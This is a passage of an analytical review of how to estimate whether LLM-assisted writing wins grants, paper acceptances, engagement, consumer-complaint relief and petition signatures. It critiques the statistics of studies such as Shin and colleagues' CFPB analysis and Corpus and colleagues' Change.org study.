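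Studying only successes can also create relationships that don't exist among all submissions. For example, a funder might receive 4,000 proposals, half with strong ideas and half with weak ones, with half of each group LLM-assisted. It accepts 40% of strong proposals with LLM help and 30% without, and 20% of weak proposals with help and 5% without. Among funded proposals, 67% of the LLM-assisted ones have strong ideas, compared with 86% of the others. Anyone who saw only the funded proposals might conclude that researchers with weak ideas use LLMs more, although both groups used them equally often.

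The researcher could fill the gap with a random sample of all submissions, even without knowing which of them succeeded. The success rate of LLM-assisted proposals is

LLM-assisted share of funded proposals × overall success rate / LLM-assisted share of all proposals.

In the first row of the table, 12.5% of all proposals are LLM-assisted, which gives 20% × 25% / 12.5% = 40%. She would have to use the text as submitted, because a scientist might use ChatGPT to polish the public abstract after winning the grant. The CFPB's public file lists refusals as well as relief, so it isn't missing the failures, but it includes customers' own descriptions only if they agreed to publish them.

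### Confidential grant proposals from two universities

Universities keep copies of the proposals their researchers submit, including those that were not funded. Qian and colleagues obtained these records from two large American research universities, covering about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025.

Qian and colleagues used the mixture method to estimate α for each proposal's abstract. They took the human word frequencies from public abstracts of grants starting in 2021 and the LLM frequencies from GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts. Among proposals for 2023 to 2025, the estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one around 10% to 15%.

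They then related α to whether the agency funded the proposal, controlling for the amount requested in every regression. Each estimate in the table is the difference in funding probability, in percentage points, between an abstract with an α of 0% and one with an α of 100%. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Fixed effects | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (6) | 3 (7) |
| Year and field | 6 (6) | −1 (7) |
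| Year, field and investigator | 19 (5) | 2 (9) |

The last row compares proposals by the same scientist. At the NIH, an increase in α from the 25th to the 75th percentile is associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher. At the NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant association.

This is not strong evidence that the agencies differ. The 95% confidence interval for the NSF runs from about −16 to +21 points, which includes the NIH estimate of 19. The two estimates differ by 17 points, with a standard error of about 11 if we treat them as independent, so the difference could be due to chance. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may reward incremental, feasible projects more, but call this speculative.

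The NIH association is significant only with investigator fixed effects. One explanation is that scientists who use LLMs heavily are less successful to begin with, which would hide a benefit when comparing different people. But the last row also counts each proposal once for every combination of investigator and field, so one with three investigators and two fields counts six times. The NIH regression has 1,783 rows without fixed effects and 5,632 with all of them. Some of the increase from 6 to 19 points could therefore come from giving large teams more weight. Qian and colleagues got similar results when they used only one field per proposal, but a proposal could still count once for each investigator.

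They call the result a correlation because scientists choose when to use an LLM. A scientist might write an ambitious proposal herself and let ChatGPT draft a safe one that extends her earlier work. If the NIH prefers safe projects, the ChatGPT proposal will do better even if ChatGPT's writing makes no difference. Investigator fixed effects can't remove this problem, because the same scientist can choose differently for each proposal.

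Proposals with a higher α were closer in content to work the agency had recently funded, which is some evidence that the projects do differ. LLM style doesn't seem to explain this, since having GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts barely changed how close they were to earlier grants. The LLM may have led scientists to safer ideas, or they may have chosen it for ideas that were already safe. If the LLM changed the ideas, the funding gain would be part of the effect of LLM help, but it wouldn't show that LLM prose is more persuasive.

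Measurement error could also contribute, because the human word frequencies come only from funded abstracts. This is less worrying because removing 139 promotional words that earlier research linked to funding success hardly changed the estimates of α. Running the same regression on proposals from before ChatGPT would be a more direct test.

Some outcomes are missing even from this archive, because agencies had not decided on every proposal when the universities supplied the data. Qian and colleagues analyze the content of 2,532 NIH proposals from 2023 to 2025, but the funding outcomes of only 1,783. The other 749 were presumably still pending. If agencies reject proposals faster than they fund them, the most recent proposals with known outcomes will include too many rejections. Since LLM use was rising, that could make LLM-assisted proposals look less successful than they are.

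### Peer reviews of accepted and rejected papers

The machine learning conference ICLR publishes a paper's reviews whether or not it accepts the paper. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10 and explain their scores. An area chair, who oversees the reviews, then recommends acceptance or rejection. A review is therefore a message that could persuade the area chair, and the outcome is recorded.

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted for the 2024 conference. To estimate the false positive rate, they used reviews from before ChatGPT, of which GPTZero flagged 1.7%. GPTZero's chief technology officer told them the company had not trained the detector on those reviews, which makes this rate more credible. After subtracting it, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were LLM-assisted,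 but they did not correct for LLM-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

The first comparison was between reviews of the same paper, so the paper's quality could not explain a difference in scores. LLM-assisted reviews had scores 0.14 points higher on average. When an LLM-assisted and a human-written review had different scores, the LLM-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. This comparison doesn't control for the reviewer, and less careful or more generous reviewers may be more likely to use an LLM.

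To compare acceptance rates, one study matched each paper that had exactly one LLM-assisted review to a similar paper with only human-written reviews. The matched papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an LLM-assisted score of 8 might be matched to one with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an LLM-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

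This doesn't show that LLM-written reviews persuade area chairs better. In the example, the area chair may accept the first paper because its last score is 8 instead of 7, not because of the review's text. A persuasive unfavourable review should also make acceptance less likely, so a higher acceptance rate is the wrong measure of how persuasive unfavourable reviews are. A better test would match papers on all their scores, including the score from the LLM-assisted review. If LLM-written reviews were more persuasive, favourable ones would raise acceptance more than human-written reviews with the same score, and unfavourable ones would lower it more.

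### Likes, upvotes, replies and ratings

When no decision is on record, researchers often use a proxy, a response that is easier to observe. The survey by Noels and colleagues includes studies that measure how much engagement a text gets or how persuasive people judge it to be. Besides persuasion, these proxies also depend on how many people see the message, how a site ranks it, and what moderators remove.

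| Proxy | Exposure | Ranking | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | An author with more followers gets more views | Early likes can lead a site to show the post to more people | Deleted posts are usually missing from the data |
| Upvotes | The readers are often members of one community who already agree | Votes move a post up the page, where it collects more votes | Moderators may delete posts that look machine-written |
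| Replies | A spam filter can hide an email from its recipient | A post that starts an argument may rise because of the replies | Moderators may delete replies or close a thread |
| Rated persuasiveness | Researchers pay people to read every message | No site ranks the messages, but researchers choose which to include | If the messages come from a website, deleted ones are missing |

The number of likes a post gets is the number of people who saw it multiplied by the share who liked it. An LLM-assisted appeal seen by 1,000 people and liked by 5% of them gets 50 likes, while a human-written one seen by 500 people and liked by 6% gets 30, even though a larger share of its readers liked it. Petition signatures also depend on how many people see the petition.

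Ranking can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in likes. Suppose a site shows every post to 100 people, then shows those that get at least five likes to another 10,000. A post that 5% of readers like has a 56% chance of reaching the larger audience, and one that 4% like has a 37% chance. On average, the first will get about 287 likes and the second about 152, a nearly twofold difference, although readers are only a quarter more likely to like the first. A researcher with access to the site's view counts could compare likes among the first 100 viewers, before ranking changes how many people see each post.

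Moderation can make LLM-assisted comments look better by removing the worst ones. Suppose LLM-assisted and human-written comments both average 10 upvotes, and moderators then delete the 30% of LLM-assisted comments that are most obviously machine-written. If the deleted comments averaged 3 upvotes, the remaining LLM-assisted ones average 13.

Even without these problems, engagement is not the same as persuasion. Noels and colleagues describe a study that trained LLMs on Brexit referendum data to maximise engagement. The models could produce highly viral posts by adapting to the mood of a social network. Such a post can get many likes from people who already agreed with it. Replies are just as ambiguous, since people who disagree may be more likely to answer than people the message convinced.

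Every rater reads the message, so ratings avoid differences in exposure but are less realistic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) notes that, outside survey experiments, people must both receive a persuasive message and accept it. In that study, a chatbot that argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. Different proxies can also give conflicting results. In one group whose chatbot was instructed to persuade, participants rated it as more persuasive but were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

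A proxy can give the right comparison if it has the same relationship to the real outcome for LLM-assisted and human-written messages. Suppose a charity's LLM-assisted appeals get 120 likes each and its human-written ones get 100, but only 5% of people who like the LLM-assisted appeals donate, compared with 10% of people who like the human-written ones. The LLM-assisted appeals would get 20% more likes and 40% fewer donations. The charity could discover this by matching likes to donations for a sample of appeals, but only if it checked the two kinds separately.

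## Consumer complaints: inferred authorship matched with recorded relief

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) complaint file records the recipient's decision, including refusals, which chatbot logs and archives of funded grants leave out. It doesn't record whether an LLM wrote the complaint, so Shin and colleagues inferred this with a detector, publishing their results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in February 2026. They estimate that writing with an LLM raises a customer's chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Complaints that look LLM-written clearly succeeded more often, but the interval greatly understates the uncertainty about whether the LLM was the reason.

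### The complaints and their labels

The study covers 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015, when customers' own descriptions first appear in the data, to March 2024. Companies usually answer within 15 days, or within 60 if they need longer.

Shin and colleagues scored every complaint with a commercial detector, which their preprint identifies as Winston AI. They call a complaint "likely AI" if it scores at least 99% and "likely human" if it scores at most 5%, because the scores cluster at the two ends. Their comparison of outcomes excludes the complaints in between, which probably include many human drafts that an LLM edited. The "likely human" group probably contains some LLM text too, since the alpha that Liang and colleagues estimated for complaints is well above the share that this detector ever flagged.

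Flagged complaints were almost absent before ChatGPT and became common soon after its release, which is good evidence that the detector picks up a real change in the writing. The increase came first in zip codes where many residents speak a language other than English at home, but by 2024 flagged complaints were spread fairly evenly across zip codes.

As a further check, Shin and colleagues ran a second detector, OriginalityAI, on complaints from April 2022 to March 2023. The two detectors agreed on 94.1% of them, but this is weak evidence because people wrote most complaints in that period themselves. If one detector flagged 1% of complaints and another flagged 5%, and their flags were unrelated, they would still agree about 94% of the time. The rise in OriginalityAI's flags, from about 3% of complaints before December 2022 to 11% by March 2023, is better evidence. The earlier 3% must be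 nearly all false positives, so the choice of detector matters most in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when real use was still low.

### Relief rates of 49.3% and 39.9%

The main comparison uses 244,407 complaints from December 2022 to March 2024. Companies granted monetary or non-monetary relief in 49.3% of the likely-AI complaints and 39.9% of the likely-human ones, a gap of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 10.4). The test statistics imply that about 4% of these complaints, or roughly 10,000, were in the likely-AI group.

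About half of the gap comes from when people complained and what they complained about. After controlling for time trends and some 200 types of problem, Shin and colleagues find a difference of 0.199 in the log-odds of relief (the logarithm of the number of successes per failure). Starting from a 40% chance of relief, that is a gain of about 5 percentage points. Controlling for time is essential because relief rates were also changing for other reasons. Companies granted relief in 32.5% of all complaints in the year before ChatGPT's release. The rate was 7.4 percentage points higher for the likely-human complaints filed afterwards, which had little or no help from an LLM.

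The reported relief rates differ between versions of the study, so it helps to check which version a cited rate comes from. Shin and Kim's February 2024 preprint gave a relief rate of 56.3% for likely-AI complaints, but its own regression table implies 43.7%. The two figures add up to 100%, so 56.3% is probably the share that got no relief. A later survey of research on LLM persuasion repeated the wrong figure. The current rates match the regression table in the appendix to the February 2025 preprint, where Shin and colleagues report a constant of −0.408 and a likely-AI coefficient of 0.381. These convert to a baseline rate of 39.9% and a rate of 49.3% for likely-AI complaints.

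### The instruments and the 6.9-point estimate

An adjusted gap of 5 points could still reflect differences between customers who use ChatGPT and those who don't. To address this, Shin and colleagues use two zip-code instruments, internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home, both measured before ChatGPT existed. People without an internet connection can hardly use ChatGPT, and people who find English difficult have more reason to use it. The language measure is rough because it also counts bilingual people who write perfect English.

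In their preprint, Shin and colleagues add that internet access tends to go with money and education, while language barriers tend to go with disadvantage. A single hidden factor is therefore unlikely to bias both instruments in the same way.

The statistical method is two-stage residual inclusion. The first regression predicts each complaint's chance of a likely-AI label from the instruments, the month, the state, the product, the type of problem and the zip code's income, education, employment and number of households. The residual, meaning the actual label minus the prediction, serves as a proxy for the customer's unrecorded reasons for using an LLM. The second regression predicts relief from the label, the residual, the same controls and a numerical summary of the text.

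The coefficient on the label is 0.339 in log-odds, or 6.9 percentage points when the second regression is linear. The coefficient on the residual is −0.031. Shin and colleagues interpret the minus sign as negative selection, meaning that the customers most inclined to use an LLM, for reasons not in the data, would have done worse than others if they hadn't used one. They conclude that LLMs act as an "equalizer" and suggest that the CFPB build LLM help into its complaint form.

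Their coefficients imply that about 2.6 of the 6.9 points depend on this inference. For a complaint with a 4% predicted chance of the label, the linear model fits an adjusted gap of about 4.3 points between flagged and unflagged complaints, then adds the other 2.6 to offset the inferred disadvantage.

### Why the interval is so narrow

An instrumental-variable estimate is normally much less precise than a simple comparison because it uses only the small part of the variation in LLM use that the instruments predict. That part is tiny here. If two otherwise similar zip codes differ by 10 percentage points in internet access, the first regression predicts a difference of only about 0.34 percentage points in the share of flagged complaints.

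Shin and colleagues do not show how precise an ordinary linear instrumental-variable estimate would be, but their published figures are enough for a rough calculation:

standard error ≈ standard deviation of relief / (standard deviation of the label × √χ²).

χ² measures how strongly the two instruments jointly predict the label. In the regression with both instruments, the z-values are 3.6 for internet access and 4.6 for language. Together with the z-values for each instrument on its own, these imply a χ² of about 28.5. The standard deviation is about 0.49 for relief and 0.196 for the label, so the standard error is 0.49 / (0.196 × √28.5), or about 47 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±92 points. If the controls explained a sixth of the variation in relief, the interval would shrink to about ±85 points.

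The published interval is ±2 points. The instruments can't have supplied that precision, and the results for each instrument separately confirm this. In an ordinary linear estimate, using both instruments instead of internet access alone would halve the standard error. In the published table it hardly changes:

| Instruments | Joint strength (χ²) | Estimated effect (log-odds) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
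| Internet access | 7.1 | 0.338 | 0.056 |
| Language | 15.7 | 0.338 | 0.059 |
| Both | 28.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

The near-identical estimates look like two independent confirmations. They are also what we would expect if the instruments hardly mattered.

#### What the residual adds

The extra precision comes from the way Shin and colleagues standardize the residual. If p is the predicted chance of the label,

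standardized residual = (label − p) / √(p × (1 − p)),

where the label is 1 for likely AI and 0 for likely human. A flagged complaint gets a large residual if flags were rare for that month and type of problem, and a small one if they were common. The model can therefore separate the effect of the label from the effect of the residual by comparing months and types of problem, even if the instruments contribute nothing.

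The table below uses the published coefficients to calculate the fitted gap in the chance of relief at different levels of predicted use, assuming an unflagged complaint has a 40% chance of relief.

| Predicted chance of a flag | Residual if flagged | Residual if not flagged | Fitted gap in relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 points |
| 4% | 4.9 | −0.2 | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 3.0 | −0.3 | 5.8 points |

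In the model, flagged complaints do barely better than others where flags were rare, and clearly better where they were common. The model's explanation for the difference is selection. Under this explanation, people who used ChatGPT when hardly anyone else did had unusually poor chances of relief, and using the LLM made up for that disadvantage.

False flags would produce the same pattern, because they shrink the observed gap most where LLM use is rare. The gap would also have grown if LLMs improved during 2023, or if customers learned to use them better. If any of these explains the pattern, both the negative selection and the 2.6 points that the model adds for it are at least partly artefacts.

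Shin and colleagues defend their choice of residual by citing statistical work on treatments that few people receive. They also calculate their standard errors by repeating the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets, which accounts for uncertainty in the first regression. But each repetition uses the same form of model, so if that form is wrong, all 1,000 estimates will share the error.

### Could internet access or language affect relief directly?

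Internet access and language must affect relief only through LLM use. Shin and colleagues argue that this is plausible because the bureau instructs complaint handlers, in its manual, to focus on the customer's account of events. A handler can see the billing address but is unlikely to look up broadband access in that area.

Even if the handler knows none of this, the assumption fails if people in well-connected areas have different cases, keep better records or use different banks. There is evidence of such differences. *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021) found that complaints from zip codes with the lowest incomes and the largest African American populations were about 30% less likely to result in financial restitution than complaints from high-income zip codes with few African American residents.

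Customers' own behaviour seems to explain part of this. Haendler and Heimer (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, conclude that financial sophistication and self-advocacy are critical to getting redress. According to the abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database yields payout of $1,470*, customers with more income and education more often ask for a refund explicitly, allege fraud and send supporting documents. Shin and colleagues control for average income and education in the zip code but not for its racial composition, and the public file doesn't contain the supporting documents.

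#### The test on complaints from before ChatGPT

If the instruments affect relief other than through LLM use, they should also have predicted relief before ChatGPT's release. Shin and colleagues tested this on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022 and found no statistically significant relationship between either instrument and relief. The coefficient was −0.064 for internet access (95% confidence interval −0.254 to 0.126) and 0.007 for language (−0.048 to 0.062).

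These intervals are wide compared with the effect the instrument is supposed to transmit. According to the study's estimates, 10 points more internet access means about 0.34 points more LLM use, and LLM assistance raises a complaint's chance of relief by 6.9 points, so relief should differ between the two zip codes by about 0.02 points. If the test's coefficients are log-odds, its interval allows a direct effect anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.3 points for the same difference in internet access. If they are changes in probability, the range is more than four times as wide. In both cases, the test can't rule out direct effects more than ten times as large as the 0.02-point difference. The same is true of the language instrument.

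Effects of that size would greatly change an ordinary instrumental-variable estimate. If better record-keeping raised relief by 0.1 percentage points in the better-connected zip code, the estimate would divide that increase by the 0.34-point difference in LLM use, adding 29 points to the estimated effect.

An earlier version of the test, in Shin and colleagues' February 2025 preprint, did find a relationship. The pre-ChatGPT coefficient for internet access was 0.191 (standard error 0.093), just significant at the 5% level. That version did not control for the content of the text. Adding those controls may have adjusted for a real difference between the cases that people in different areas bring. But passing the test depends on the choice of controls, and a non-significant result is weak support anyway because the test has so little power.

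### Controls that come from the finished text

Shin and colleagues compare complaints about similar grievances by converting each text into a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and controlling for all 384. They argue that an effect that remains, which they call the presentation effect, must come from how the complaint is written, not from what it says.

The embeddings are computed from the text after ChatGPT has edited it, so controlling for them removes any benefit from changes it made to the content. Embeddings also reflect some of the style, so controlling for them may also remove part of the effect of presentation.

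Such controls can also distort the comparison. If two complaints have nearly the same final text but only one was LLM-assisted, the customer who needed the LLM may have started with a more confused account and thinner evidence. Matching on the final text would then pair her with someone who had a stronger case, and an analyst could mistake that difference for negative selection in the whole population.

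The preprint's estimate without text controls was 0.473 in log-odds, or about 12 percentage points from a 40% base. The published paper's estimate was 0.339. We can't tell how much of the drop comes from fairer comparisons and how much from removing part of the LLM's effect. To find out, we would need the text from before ChatGPT changed it, which the bureau never receives.

### The robustness checks

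Shin and colleagues tried many other versions of the analysis in the published paper and the preprint. Every version below gives a positive, statistically significant effect. The last column converts log-odds into percentage points, again from a base of 40%.

| Version | Coefficient | Approximate gain in relief |
|---|---|---|
| Published, with text controls | 0.339 | 8 points |
| Published, linear second regression | 0.069 (probability) | 6.9 points |
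| Published, summary of the text in both regressions | 0.079 (probability) | 7.9 points |
| Preprint, no text controls | 0.473 | 12 points |
| Preprint, fixed effects for the 200 largest companies | 0.188 | 5 points |
| Preprint, raw residual | 1.315 | 31 points |
| Preprint, deviance residual | 1.992 | 43 points |
| Preprint, linear in both regressions | 0.296 (probability) | 30 points |

The estimate keeps its sign but moves from 12 points to 31 or 43 when only the formula for the residual changes. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this variation and prefer the standardized residual because raw residuals can cause problems in some settings. That may be a good reason for their choice, but an interval of 4.9 to 8.9 points doesn't include any uncertainty about which formula to use.

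The version that is linear in both regressions is the closest to a textbook instrumental-variable estimate. Its standard error should be about 45 points, but the appendix gives 3.2. The same table lists fixed effects for each zip code. Both instruments have a single value per zip code, so if that entry is correct, the fixed effects would absorb them completely and the estimate would have to come from something other than the instruments.

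The check with company fixed effects is more informative because it compares complaints about the same company, and some companies grant relief much more readily than others. The estimate falls from 0.473 to 0.188, so much of the original effect reflected which companies LLM users complained about.

#### Areas that took up ChatGPT and areas that did not

Shin and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which doesn't need the instruments. They compared zip codes that had at least one likely-AI complaint after ChatGPT's release with zip codes that had none. Relief rose by 5.7 points more in the first group, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 6.3.

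This is too large to be the effect of LLM use. The 5.7 points are an average over all complaints in those areas, most of which were not LLM-assisted. If 10% were, those complaints would have had to gain 57 points on average. If 4% were, they would have had to gain over 140 points, which is impossible.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups of zip codes differ in how many complaints their residents send. When 4% of complaints are flagged, a zip code with three complaints has a 12% chance of at least one flag, while a zip code with 100 has a 98% chance. The analysis therefore partly compares places with many complaints to places with few. Anything that raised relief in places with many complaints after November 2022, such as a change in how credit bureaus handle disputes in big cities, would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

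### Three experiments with edited complaints

The field data can't show how a company would have answered the same grievance if it had been worded differently. Shin and colleagues therefore ran three preregistered experiments in which ChatGPT edited the wording but the grievance stayed the same.

They first asked 212 people what they would want ChatGPT to improve in a complaint. Clarity, coherence and professionalism ranked above assertiveness and politeness. For the first two experiments, they had ChatGPT write three versions of each of 20 short complaints, one to improve each of the top three qualities. Another 490 people rated the results. Editing for any one quality raised the ratings for all three, usually by more than a point on a seven-point scale, so it hardly matters which of the three a customer asks for.

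In the experiments themselves, participants rated their willingness to offer compensation from 1 to 7, and nobody saw two versions of the same complaint.

| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Gain from editing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 people from an online panel | 20 originals, 60 edited versions | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 people with a degree and experience in finance | Same as in experiment 1 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
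| 3 | 406 people with experience in finance | 50 originals, 50 edited versions of similar length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

A gain of 0.31 is more than half of the 0.55-point difference that the pilot study found between complaints that companies had actually compensated and the rest. But the edited complaints in the first two experiments were also longer. When Shin and colleagues kept the length similar, the gain was about half as large. They also used different complaints, so length may not fully explain the smaller gain.

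How much editing helps also seems to depend on whether readers are thinking about the writing. In the preprint's near-copy of experiment 1, 210 participants also rated each complaint's clarity, coherence and professionalism right after deciding on compensation. Editing raised their compensation rating by 0.74. In another of the preprint's experiments, Shin and colleagues told 400 people with experience in finance to use either clarity or professionalism as their main criterion, and the gain was 1.01. A participant who has just answered three questions about the writing will probably look for good writing in the next complaint. Bank employees work under different instructions, and their attention to style could be closer to either case.

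These experiments are the best evidence in the study that LLM editing itself can make a complaint more persuasive, because readers were randomly assigned to versions. They don't support the 6.9-point figure, because there is no known way to convert a third of a point on a rating scale into percentage points of relief. They also can't show whether people who struggle with writing gain more than others, because the researchers wrote the prompts.

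### What companies report as relief

A company chooses its own response category, and the bureau doesn't check each choice. Under the bureau's definitions, monetary relief must be objective, measurable and verifiable. Non-monetary relief is vaguer and can include anything the company does, beyond giving an explanation, to address some of the complaint, such as offering an alternative to foreclosure.

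Shin and colleagues count both monetary and non-monetary relief as success, since a loan modification that saves someone's home can be worth far more than a refunded fee. But a broader category leaves more room for companies to label the same outcome differently. Suppose a company deletes one disputed entry from a credit report and rejects four others. It could record this as non-monetary relief, or it could write a long letter and choose "closed with explanation". If well-written complaints made companies record relief more carefully, using an LLM would appear to win customers relief they were getting anyway.

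It would help to know how customers judged the responses, but the database field for whether a customer disputed the response has had no usable variation since April 2017, long before ChatGPT was released. Separate estimates for monetary relief would at least show whether the effect holds where relief is strictly defined and the company has to pay.

### Template letters and credit-repair firms

Many complaints reuse text from other complaints. Shin and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 complaints that their detector had scored as fully human. They found that 84 were exact duplicates of other complaints, and they discarded another 47 because they were very similar to others. Copies and near-copies made up more than 40% of the sample, and some cited sections of the Fair Credit Reporting Act by number. Lawyers may have sent some of these for clients. Credit-repair firms, which charge people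 for disputing entries on their credit reports, are another likely source.

Templates affect the comparison because they are counted in the likely-human group. If 28% of that group's complaints are copied letters and companies grant relief to 25% of them, the other complaints must succeed 45.7% of the time for the group to average 39.9%. The likely-AI complaints would then have a lead of only 3.6 points over individually written human complaints, compared with 9.4 points over the whole likely-human group. If companies instead granted relief to 55% of the copied letters, the lead over individually written complaints would be about 15 points.

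Shin and colleagues report that removing duplicate complaints changes neither the direction nor the statistical significance of their results, so exact copies alone don't explain the association. They don't say there how much the size of the association changes, and near-copies with a new name and account number could survive the filter.

LLMs make such copies harder to spot, because a firm can now have ChatGPT reword its letter for each client. Each version would count as a separate LLM-assisted complaint, even though one firm chose the legal strategy and the clients. If that strategy works, part of the 9.4-point gap comes from hiring a professional. The problem has probably grown as complaints have surged since the study ended.

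### Customers who would not have complained before

ChatGPT may also change who complains, which Shin and colleagues call an important limitation. Someone who used to write off a $12 fee because a complaint took an hour may now send one in five minutes. If banks refund small fees without much argument, LLM-assisted complaints will succeed more often even if the writing makes no difference. The bias goes the other way if ChatGPT encourages people with hopeless cases. The instruments don't solve this, because internet access and language could affect who complains as well as how they write. The experiments avoid the problem only by using complaints that people had already sent.

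The published texts are also a selected sample, because customers had to agree to publication. Customers who write their own complaints might be embarrassed by a messy but well-founded one and keep it private, while those with a polished ChatGPT version let the bureau publish it. The public file would then be missing some of the strongest human-written cases. Shin and colleagues therefore limit their main conclusion to public complaints. Bureau staff could run the detector on the private complaints to see whether the gap is the same.

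### The end of published narratives

Nobody will be able to extend the study with new public data. On 14 August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing customers' narratives and the visualizations based on them. It argued that the narratives are one-sided and unverified, that they can mislead consumers and harm companies' reputations, and that it had never been required to publish them.

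The bureau is moving the narratives it has already published to its online reading room for freedom-of-information releases, and Shin and colleagues have put their datasets and code on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. Researchers can still test other forms of the model, remove near-copies or relabel the complaints with a better detector. To do this with the reading-room files, they will need complaint numbers or some other way to match each text to the company's response.

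The CFPB will keep collecting complaints and monitoring how companies answer them. It will share complaint information with bank regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and other federal and state agencies, and release certain data in response to freedom-of-information requests. The announcement doesn't list which of the other fields, such as the company's response category, will stay public. Even if they all do, outsiders will see only whether relief rates change, because they will have no text from which to infer who used an LLM. Only the bureau and the agencies that receive its data will be in a position to study whether banks have begun to discount polished complaints.

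## Writing tools built into platforms: comparing people with and without access

In studies of bank complaints, researchers have to guess who used an LLM. When a company builds a writing tool into its website's forms, it at least has a record of who could have used it. If some users get the tool before others, researchers can compare how success rates change in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. This comparison needs no authorship labels, so detector errors can't bias it. It also avoids bias from writers choosing whether to use the tool, as long as the company's release schedule determines who has access.

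Comparing people with and without access measures the effect of access. To estimate the effect of use, researchers also need to know how often people used the tool. Freelancer.com logged this for job applications, but researchers knew only who had access for petitions on Change.org. The tools clearly changed the writing on both sites, but there is no robust evidence that they made it more successful.

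### An eleven-week delay on Change.org

Anyone can start a petition on Change.org, and people who sign it can leave a comment. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Writers in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had it from the start of October, and writers in Australia from late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the eleven weeks in between to estimate the effect of access. The delay had logistical causes, so it doesn't seem to have depended on how well Australian petitions were doing.

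Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and used 279,131 of them, all in English and from the four countries, in the main comparison. The "before" period runs from January 2022 to March 2023. They left out the next six months, when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

| Measure | Before the tool | Change due to access (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (47 to 60) |
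| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.24 | +0.06 (0.05 to 0.06) |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.51 points (−6.36 to 1.34) |

Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions from before and after the launch, and the average persuasiveness score rose from 2.46 to 3.12 out of 5. But the share of petitions with a comment did not rise, and the share with at least ten signatures fell by an estimated 5.33 percentage points.

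The fall in signatures is statistically significant in the main analysis, but this is weak evidence of harm because Australia is the only comparison country and supplied under 6% of the petitions. The main analysis accounts for shocks that hit every country in the same month, but not for anything that affected only Australia throughout the eleven weeks, such as a run of popular local campaigns. When Corpus and colleagues allowed errors to be correlated within each country, the intervals widened to −11.6 to 0.95 points for signatures and −8.31 to 3.29 points for comments. They prefer the narrower intervals because four countries are too few for the wider ones to be reliable, but having so few countries is also a reason to doubt any precise estimate from this comparison.

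### From the effect of access to the effect of use

If the tool affects only the messages people write with it, then

effect of use = effect of access / (share of messages that are LLM-assisted with access − share without access).

Change.org's public data don't show who used the tool, so Corpus and colleagues trained a classifier on drafts they had generated with it. They estimated that people used the tool for over half of the petitions written with access to it. If the share was exactly half and the other petitions were unaffected, a 2.51-point fall in the average over all petitions means a fall of about 5.0 points for the LLM-assisted ones. The interval also doubles, to between −12.7 and 2.7 points. The study therefore doesn't rule out that using the tool slightly raised a petition's chance of getting a comment, from 35% to nearly 38%.

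The estimate of half may overstate how much LLM use differed between the countries. In the last week before Australians got the tool, the classifier flagged 67.9% of petitions in the other three countries and 27.7% in Australia. Some of the Australian flags were false, since the classifier had flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The rest probably came from people using ChatGPT or similar programs. If writers elsewhere switched from ChatGPT to the built-in tool, access raised overall LLM use by only about 40 percentage points.

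| Increase in LLM use | Effect of use on comments | 95% interval, main analysis | 95% interval, errors related within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | −5.0 points | −12.7 to 2.7 | −16.6 to 6.6 |
| 40 points | −6.3 points | −15.9 to 3.4 | −20.8 to 8.2 |

The formula fails if the tool also affects petitions that people write without it. Petitions became more alike after the launch, and readers who tire of similar petitions might ignore those written without the tool too. Part of the 2.51-point fall would then come from those petitions, and dividing the whole fall by the increase in use would overstate the tool's harm to its users.

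### Writers who started two petitions

A tool could also appear to fail because it attracts weaker writers. Corpus and colleagues found no sign of an influx, since the number of people starting petitions stayed close to what earlier trends predicted. They also followed 4,611 people who each wrote two petitions. Among those who gained access between the two, 40.5% of first petitions received a comment, compared with 35.7% of second petitions. Their odds of a comment fell by 25%, a statistically significant drop.

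But second petitions also did worse among people whose access never changed. The odds fell by 18% for those who had no access either time and by 34% for those who had it both times. The right comparison is between people who gained access and people who never had it. The odds fell by a further 9% for those who gained access, but the study's standard errors imply a 95% interval from 28% lower to 16% higher. These writers' petitions therefore add little evidence that the tool did harm. They do confirm that it made petitions longer, since second petitions were 39% longer for people who gained access and only 6% to 7% longer for the others.

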